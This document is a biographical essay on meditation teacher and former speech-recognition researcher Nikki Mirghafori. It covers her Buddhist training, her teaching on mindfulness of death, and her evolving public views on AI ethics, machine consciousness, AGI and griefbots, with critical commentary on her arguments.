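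About a year later she took the teacher training at CCARE, the Stanford centre for compassion research, which prepared her to teach its eight-week course, Compassion Cultivation Training. The course draws on metta, the Theravada practice of wishing others well, and on tonglen, a Tibetan practice in which people imagine breathing in someone's suffering and breathing out relief. Participants begin with people they love, move on to people they feel neutral about and finish with people they find difficult. They also practise noticing what they have in common with others in ordinary situations.

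The UCLA certificate qualified her to lead secular mindfulness courses, and the Stanford one to teach that particular compassion course. Neither is a university degree. Her doctorate is from Berkeley, where she was later a visiting scholar. The description of her episode of Slo Mo, a podcast by the former Google executive Mo Gawdat, incorrectly says that she studied at Stanford and UCLA and then became a visiting professor at Berkeley. The biography beneath it gives the correct degree and position and names the two training centres.

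In 2012 Kornfield invited her to join the teacher training that Spirit Rock, IMS and IMC ran together. According to Spirit Rock, the most senior teachers chose trainees for their depth of practice, maturity of understanding and compassion. The training lasted four to six years and included Buddhist texts and history, meditation techniques and the role of a teacher. Trainees also assisted at many retreats and spent hundreds of hours in practice interviews, the private meetings in which a teacher asks about a student's meditation.

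Fronsdal and Guy Armstrong, another senior teacher, mentored Mirghafori. She completed the training in 2016, and the three centres authorized her to lead residential retreats. This authorization was broader than Pa Auk's because it covered insight meditation in general. It was based on years of supervised teaching and came from institutions that could give her retreats to lead. Pa Auk's authorization is more specialized and covers a method that few teachers at American insight centres have studied with him.

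### Her posts at Spirit Rock and IMC

By 2018 Mirghafori was on Spirit Rock's Teachers Council, which is responsible for the centre's spiritual direction and meditation programmes. She also joined the board of directors, a group of volunteer teachers and community members that makes the main decisions. Spirit Rock's *Board of Directors*, from about 2023, lists her alongside Kornfield.

The Insight Retreat Center and Tricycle's contributor page still listed her as a board member in the summer of 2026. Both describe her as a stewarding teacher at Spirit Rock and don't mention the Teachers Council, so the stewarding title may have replaced the council one.

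It is less clear whether she is still on the board of IMC. In March 2026, IMC's list of teachers described her as a board member, but parts of the list were out of date. For example, it described another teacher as "currently" in a training course that ended in 2021. Most of her other recent biographies mention that she teaches at IMC but not that she is on its board.

Insight Meditation Center (IMC) is in Redwood City, California, on the edge of Silicon Valley. It is easily confused with IMS, which is in Barre, where Mirghafori studied with Pa Auk. IMC began in 1986 as a small meditation group and bought its present building in 2001. Volunteers do all the work, and donations support the teachers. Because IMC has no accommodation, it holds longer retreats at the Insight Retreat Center, in the hills near Santa Cruz.

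Mirghafori was still teaching in 2026. Insight Meditation Center's *Schedule of Events* (2026) lists her first among the teachers of an online hour of lovingkindness practice, held every weekday evening. It also announces that she and Liz Powell will lead a metta retreat from December 13 to 20.

### Mindfulness of death

Mirghafori specializes in *maranasati*, or mindfulness of death. The main source for this practice is a short discourse, number 6.19 in the Anguttara Nikaya, a part of the Pali Canon that groups the Buddha's teachings by number. In *Mindfulness of Death*, a recorded talk for Tricycle, she bases a guided meditation on this discourse.

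In the discourse, the Buddha asks a group of monks how they practise mindfulness of death, and six of them answer. The first reflects that he might live for only one more day and night, and that even this would be enough time to follow the teaching. The next five allow themselves a day, a meal, four or five mouthfuls, one mouthful and a single breath. The Buddha calls the first four heedless and approves of the last two. Mirghafori drew the same lesson when she retold the story to Samuel, but in her version the first monk allowed himself a fortnight and only the monk with the single breath passed.

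She gave Samuel three reasons for the practice: it brings people's lives into line with their values, frees them from the fear of death, and makes it easier to support others who are dying. Mirghafori (2020) said in *Death Contemplation*, a talk at Spirit Rock, that "when we live in fear, we're not fully living".

She supported the first reason with a survey of women by a team that included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The women reported more satisfaction from prayer, worship and meditation than from television, yet on average they spent more than five times as long watching television. Mirghafori attributes this to their not feeling that time is short. But the satisfaction ratings for prayer came only from women who prayed, and others might have enjoyed it less. People may also watch television because they are tired. The survey also did not test whether thinking about death changes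 how people spend their time.

She also drew on terror management theory, a school of psychology which holds that people cling to cultural beliefs partly to control their terror of death. The theory fits her view that people avoid the subject, but it supports her remedy less well. In its best-known experiments, a brief reminder of death was supposed to make people defend their beliefs more strongly. Her case therefore depends on long, deliberate practice having a different effect from a brief reminder. That is plausible, since people often lose their fear of things they face repeatedly and in safety, but her main evidence is her own experience and that of her students. She told Samuel that if she goes a day or two without death at the front of her mind, she feels less bright and less alive.

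The gentlest practice she teaches is a set of five daily reflections, in which people recite that, like everyone, they will age, fall ill, die, live with the results of their actions and be parted from everything dear. In another, which follows the discourse directly, the meditator thinks with each breath that it could be the last. Mirghafori suggests making this vivid by imagining a burst blood vessel or a meteor, and says she has sometimes repeated the thought with indifference until it suddenly struck her as true.

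The most demanding practice is to contemplate a corpse in successive stages of decay and reflect that one's own body is of the same kind. Some monks in Asia go to places where bodies lie in the open. Mirghafori advises people to do the other practices first, and teaches this one only on retreats, where she can support anyone who finds it overwhelming. For everyday use she recommends a visible reminder of death, such as the skull and bones she once drew on a sticky note and put on her computer monitor. She advises changing the reminder from time to time, before the mind gets used to it.

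## How the two careers met in public

Mirghafori's two careers overlapped for at least five years. She was publishing on speaker recognition at ICSI when Pa Auk authorized her to teach in 2008. In 2012, the year Kornfield invited her to join the teacher training, she co-authored papers for two speech conferences. Her last research paper appeared in 2013.

Both careers grew out of a curiosity about the mind. In *Unpacking the Ethics and Quelling Fears of AI with Nikki Mirgahfori*, a podcast episode from Return on Intelligence, Mirghafori recalled reading as an undergraduate about neural networks as very simplified models of the brain. She chose artificial intelligence to study how the mind worked, and took minors in philosophy and psychology. The episode is probably from 2024, since she says she finished her doctorate nearly 26 years earlier.

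She also explained why she moved away from research. She took a year's leave of absence from Berkeley to meditate, including on three-month silent retreats at IMS, and "wasn't quite done" at the end. Around that time a chronic illness limited her energy, and she chose to use what she had for her own practice and teaching. She gave no date for the leave, but the gap in her dblp publication list between 2008 and 2011 would fit. When her host introduced her as an instructor at Berkeley, she said she no longer taught there or did hands-on research.

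Mirghafori kept one academic connection that suited both interests. According to Gawdat's *How Silence Can Awaken Your Emotional Healing*, she spent four years as a visiting scholar in Berkeley's psychology department with Eleanor Rosch. Rosch co-wrote *The Embodied Mind*, which brought Buddhist meditation into the study of cognition.

In 2016, the year of her second authorization, Mirghafori returned to Interspeech, the speech research conference that had published her last paper, to lead a guided meditation open to beginners. *Mindfulness Special Event* (Mirghafori, 2016) describes mindfulness as a refuge in busy professional lives. Its abstract mentions neither Buddhism nor artificial intelligence, so the event did not yet connect the ideas of her two careers.

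### Not-self and lines of code

Mirghafori's comparison of the self to a computer program connects her two careers. She used it to explain not-self, the Buddhist doctrine that there is no permanent owner or controller of experience in the body or mind. She told Tricycle that what appears to be an intelligent self consists of biological, psychological and cultural causes and conditions, "akin to lines of code". She added that this makes people no less amazing.

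A speech recognizer of the kind she once built illustrates the idea. When it transcribes "seven", its neural network and decoder produce the word together, though neither knows it. In her view, a person's anger similarly comes from a combination of conditions, such as poor sleep, an old grudge and a learned idea of respect. She sees the "I" who seems to be in charge as another product of such conditions.

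Working with software may make not-self easier to grasp, but it is not evidence for the doctrine, because a program could lack an inner controller while a person has one. The comparison is also awkward because, if human intelligence needs no self, a machine's lack of one is no reason to deny that it has a mind.

Mirghafori denies that programs have experience. Her position is consistent with not-self, which means that experience has no owner, not that there is no experience. A person could have experience without a self, and a program could have neither. But she needs a reason other than not-self to think that programs have no experience.

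### Karma and the makers of machines

She gave her reasons on November 2, 2017, in a public dialogue about AI and karma with Steve Omohundro, a scientist known for his work on beneficial AI. They spoke at the California Institute of Integral Studies, and Tricycle published the conversation.

Karma means "action", and Mirghafori explained that its results depend on intention. A thief and a surgeon may both cut open someone's stomach, but the karma is different. Thoughts count as actions too. Someone who remembers a friend with gratitude is more likely to say something kind, and more likely to say something vengeful after remembering the book he refused to lend.

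She applied the same test to machines. Someone might unplug a robot to rob a bank or to stop the robot from doing harm, and the karma would depend on the motive. She supposed that the karmic results of an AI program's actions rest with its creators, because automatic systems have no intentions in the human sense.

Omohundro cited AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world champion at the board game Go with moves no human had ever played. Its programmers had set its general direction but had not chosen its moves. He expected the same of future robots, so that if one killed somebody, people would have to hold the robot culpable rather than the programmer. He also described an art project in which a program used bitcoin to buy random items on the dark web, including ecstasy pills. He said the police let the exhibition finish and then "arrested the robot".

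AlphaGo is a difficulty for Mirghafori because she ties karma closely to intention. If a machine caused a death that its makers neither intended nor foresaw, they would seem to carry little karma for it, and in her view the machine has no intentions at all, so the death would be nobody's karma. She could reply that releasing an unpredictable machine is itself an intentional act, and a bad one if done carelessly. People would then still be responsible, but for recklessness rather than for killing.

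Omohundro's conclusion doesn't follow from his example either. A dog's owner doesn't choose whom the dog bites, but a court can hold the owner liable without blaming the dog.

Mirghafori concluded that technology is "agnostic" and that its karma depends on how people use it. For example, a wealthy person could control an army of AI soldiers, or society could have large numbers of AI nurses. She wanted people to use their influence as voters and consumers, and worried that AI might leave a few "haves" and a huge population of "have-nots".

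The claim of neutrality suits a general method, such as the neural network, better than a finished product. Omohundro had mentioned that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, doesn't require users to say "please". Some children, he said, had started ordering it about and then did the same to their friends and parents. Mirghafori agreed that this was a concern, since habits are karmic tendencies and a child who practises rudeness may keep it for life. If the account is right, the design itself has an influence, because the children were using the device much as its designers expected, even if nobody intended the result.

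Neither speaker cited a study of such children, who may well understand that a loudspeaker is not a friend. Omohundro thought the same mechanism could also do good, for example in an AI system that gave people live feedback as they practised speaking with more empathy.

### Whether a machine could be conscious

Mirghafori was more definite about consciousness than Omohundro. She said she was speaking less as a scientist than as someone who had practised in silence in various states of consciousness, where the mind could open in ways she had not known were possible. She did not think a material thing could access such states the way humans can.

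She also cited studies of near-death experiences in which some patients had no brain activity or blood flow to the brain during surgery, and their eyes and ears were blocked. They later reported things they had seen and heard in the operating room, and the staff confirmed their accounts. She took this as a reason to question whether consciousness depends on the brain.

Long retreats provide good evidence of what experience can be like, but much weaker evidence of what produces it. Meditators do not observe their own neurons, and an unusual brain state could produce an extraordinary state of mind. Pa Auk's method also has students analyse matter and mind separately, which may lead them to think of the two as separate things.

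The value of the near-death reports as evidence depends on when the experiences happened, and patients cannot reliably date their own memories. They may be describing what they heard before brain activity stopped or after it resumed. If some of them did perceive the room without a working brain, that would be powerful evidence against the view that neurons produce consciousness, but it would not rule out conscious machines. Consciousness would then accompany a human body that does not produce it, and Mirghafori would have to explain why it could not accompany a machine in the same way.

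Omohundro had no doubt that machines can be intelligent, if intelligence means choosing actions that achieve a goal. He did not know whether anyone could ever ascribe consciousness to them, and he thought people would find out only by building them. Even building them may not answer the question. He imagined a system that insists it is conscious and asks why anyone doubts it, but a program that has learned from human conversation could produce those words whether or not they were true.

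### Weak AI, strong AI and the uses of fear

In *How AI Really Threatens Us*, a more philosophical article for the Buddhist magazine *Lion's Roar*, Mirghafori (2019) distinguished weak AI, which simulates a mind, from strong AI, which would have one. Weak AI, she wrote, is no more a mind than a computer simulation of a hurricane is a hurricane. She also separated the idea that a machine could think from the further idea that it could be conscious. All the AI systems of the time, from virtual assistants to AlphaGo, were weak AI.

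Even the most optimistic proponents put strong AI decades away, according to the article, and Mirghafori sided with those who think it impossible. She quoted the Berkeley philosopher John Searle, who held that computers have no beliefs, desires or motivations. In Searle's best-known argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The person gives good answers without understanding them, and Searle thought the same was true of computers. Critics reply that the person and the rulebook together might understand Chinese even if the person alone does not.

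The hurricane comparison has a similar weakness. Although a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, a simulated calculator does add. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like weather or more like addition.

Mirghafori wanted readers to stop fearing superintelligent overlords so that they could attend to weak AI. People design the learning algorithms and choose the data, so the systems inherit people's biases. She mentioned mortgage software that perpetuates racial bias in lending and COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. She wrote that COMPAS rates Black defendants as a higher risk than they are. That claim is more disputed than she suggests. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people high-risk more often than white people, but its makers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both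 groups.

She considered ethical AI as important as climate change and welcomed San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition. She also praised the engineering organization IEEE for its working groups on ethical standards. According to Gawdat's biography of her, she served on an IEEE committee on measures of well-being for ethical AI.

A machine can be dangerous without having a mind in Searle's sense, which is a problem for the article's main argument. In 2017 Omohundro had defined an AI system as a program that makes decisions to achieve a goal. AlphaGo beat the world champion whether or not it wanted anything, and a far more capable program that pursued a harmful goal just as well would be dangerous even if it had no inner life. Mirghafori's own list of dangers included killing machines that operate without human oversight, which also need no beliefs or desires.

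Mirghafori argued that fear is valuable when it leads to wise action instead of paralysis. Buddhist teachings describe *hiri* and *ottappa*, the fear of remorse and the fear of others' disapproval, as guardians of the world. By this standard, fear of superintelligence could also be useful if people can do something about it.

### General AI, 2022–2024

In 2022 Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lion's Roar's *What AI Means for Buddhism* began with his case and then turned to Mirghafori. On November 17 of that year, 13 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she and James Shaheen, the editor-in-chief of Tricycle, were due to discuss whether AI could become conscious. Their online event was also due to cover human agency and the use of AI in Buddhist study.

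By 2024 the public argument was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could take on any kind of task. On January 29 Mirghafori recorded an interview for Deep Transformation, a podcast hosted by Roger Walsh and John Dupuy, who released the episode on April 4. The show notes to the episode, *Bringing Ethics and Wisdom to AI*, paraphrase her as calling AGI "only theoretical" and "fear mongering" about it a disservice. According to the notes, AI could not improve itself and might never be able to, although models had grown much larger and computers much faster.

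She made a similar argument on Return on Intelligence. She said AGI was a hypothesis that might never come true, and that even people who thought it was around the corner meant "ten, 20 years away at least". She was wrong about what those people believed. In 2023 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%.

Her definitions were clearer than in 2019. She classed ChatGPT as narrow AI, in which people define the task, the inputs and what counts as a good output. A general system would set its own learning task and move to a new field. For example, a computer-vision system might work out how to gather written data, clean it and train itself to recognize speech. She treated consciousness as a further hypothesis. The separation matters because Searle's arguments and her experience in meditation bear on whether a machine has a mind, not on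 whether it could learn new tasks.

Advances in AI since then have weakened her position on what it can do. By December 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and collecting and cleaning data and training a speech recognizer is work of that kind. People still set the overall goals, so a system that improves itself entirely on its own would be a further step. Her statement in January 2024 that self-improving AI did not exist was reasonable if she meant a system like that. The suggestion that it might never exist is much harder to defend now that AI helps to build its successors.

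Her case for paying attention to existing systems does not depend on that forecast. She pointed to image-recognition software that failed to detect dark-skinned faces, programs that screened job applicants with the same prejudices as human recruiters, and "black box" systems whose decisions nobody could explain. She also found it "scary" how little recorded speech a machine now needs to imitate someone's voice. This is a danger for her former field, because a good imitation could pass a bank's voice check, and a system that learns from successful calls would then learn from the imitation.

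Her ethical advice was to ask what a system is optimized for. Engineers always optimize something, and a company can choose shareholder returns or the good of everyone its product affects. She suggested that people making this choice imagine looking back on it with only a week or a month to live. Her host objected that investors reward growth by almost any means. She accepted that the pressure was real but said that plenty of entrepreneurs did good work within the system. For companies that do not, she mentioned accountability and the AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the US government.

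According to the Deep Transformation notes, she held that ethical AI depends on both designers and users, whereas in 2017 she had assigned the karma to the creators. She also preferred the term "benevolent AI" to "compassionate AI". The notes don't give her reason, but compassion normally means being moved by someone's suffering, and in her view no machine can be moved in that way. A machine can still do people good, and she hoped AI would help provide clean water and end hunger, and would act as a mentor.

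### Grief and everyday use

In 2025 Mirghafori applied her knowledge of death contemplation to technology for mourners. She advises AI and Faith, an organization concerned with AI and religious ethics. Its podcast episode *AI and Grief* covers griefbots (chatbots that imitate dead people, typically by learning from their messages), AI-generated afterlives and mind uploading. AI and Faith's *Artificial Intelligence and Grief Resources* lists the episode as part of a series from May and June 2025.

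According to the organization's description, such technology can "deepen or distort" mourning. A widow might find it helpful to use a griefbot once to say something she had left unsaid, but talking to it every evening might delay her acceptance of her husband's death. One of the daily reflections Mirghafori teaches is that people will be parted from everything dear to them, and a griefbot that is always available makes that fact easy to avoid.

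Mind-uploading, which is still speculative, would test her ideas about the self. By her hurricane argument, an upload would only simulate the dead person. People who want to be uploaded usually hope to preserve the self, but the doctrine of not-self holds that there was never a fixed self to preserve. The doctrine also makes uploading seem less strange. If a living person is a stream of causes and conditions, a copy that continued the stream might be that person nearly as much as the one who wakes up each morning is. Her objection would then have to rest entirely on the upload's lack of consciousness.

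*How to Practice Mindfulness in the Digital Age* (Mirghafori, 2025), published on July 31, was about people's daily use of technology. Mirghafori proposed a practice called TechSati, from *sati*, the Pali word for mindfulness. In his discourse on mindfulness, the Buddha tells meditators to know that they are walking when they walk, and Mirghafori added typing, scrolling and unlocking a phone. She advised users to feel their feet on the floor and their hands on the keyboard, and to notice a clenched jaw before sending an angry email. She also advised them to notice whether what they see on the screen feels pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, since people often scroll for a small pleasure or to escape a discomfort.

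Here she wrote that the attention economy is designed to serve advertisers rather than users' values, and she no longer described technology as neutral. Her remedies were still mostly personal, such as taking three conscious breaths before unlocking a phone or setting a timer on draining apps. These may help an individual, but they don't change the design or the advertisers' incentives.

Mirghafori returned to *hiri* and *ottappa* with a story about four people who are asked to kill a chicken. The first obeys. The second refuses because someone is watching, the third because the chicken can see him, and the fourth because he can see himself. She recommended that people who post anonymously online act with the fourth person's conscience.

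She asked whether people rely on ChatGPT to think for them or with them, and whether they prompt it kindly. Although she believes it has no feelings, she recommended kindness for its effect on the user's own mind, the same reason she had given in the case of the children and Alexa eight years earlier.

She was to lead another online discussion on October 15, 2025. Tricycle's *Interdependent Intelligence* (2025) listed the questions for discussion, including what people want to hand over to AI and what agency means if everything is interdependent. Dharma Sun also lists her as a speaker at a summit on Buddhism and AI whose themes include consciousness and alignment.

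In September 2026, the article on TechSati was still at the top of Lion's Roar's list of her articles. Neither the article nor the announcement of the October event mentions general AI, so her remarks from 2024 are her last known position on it.
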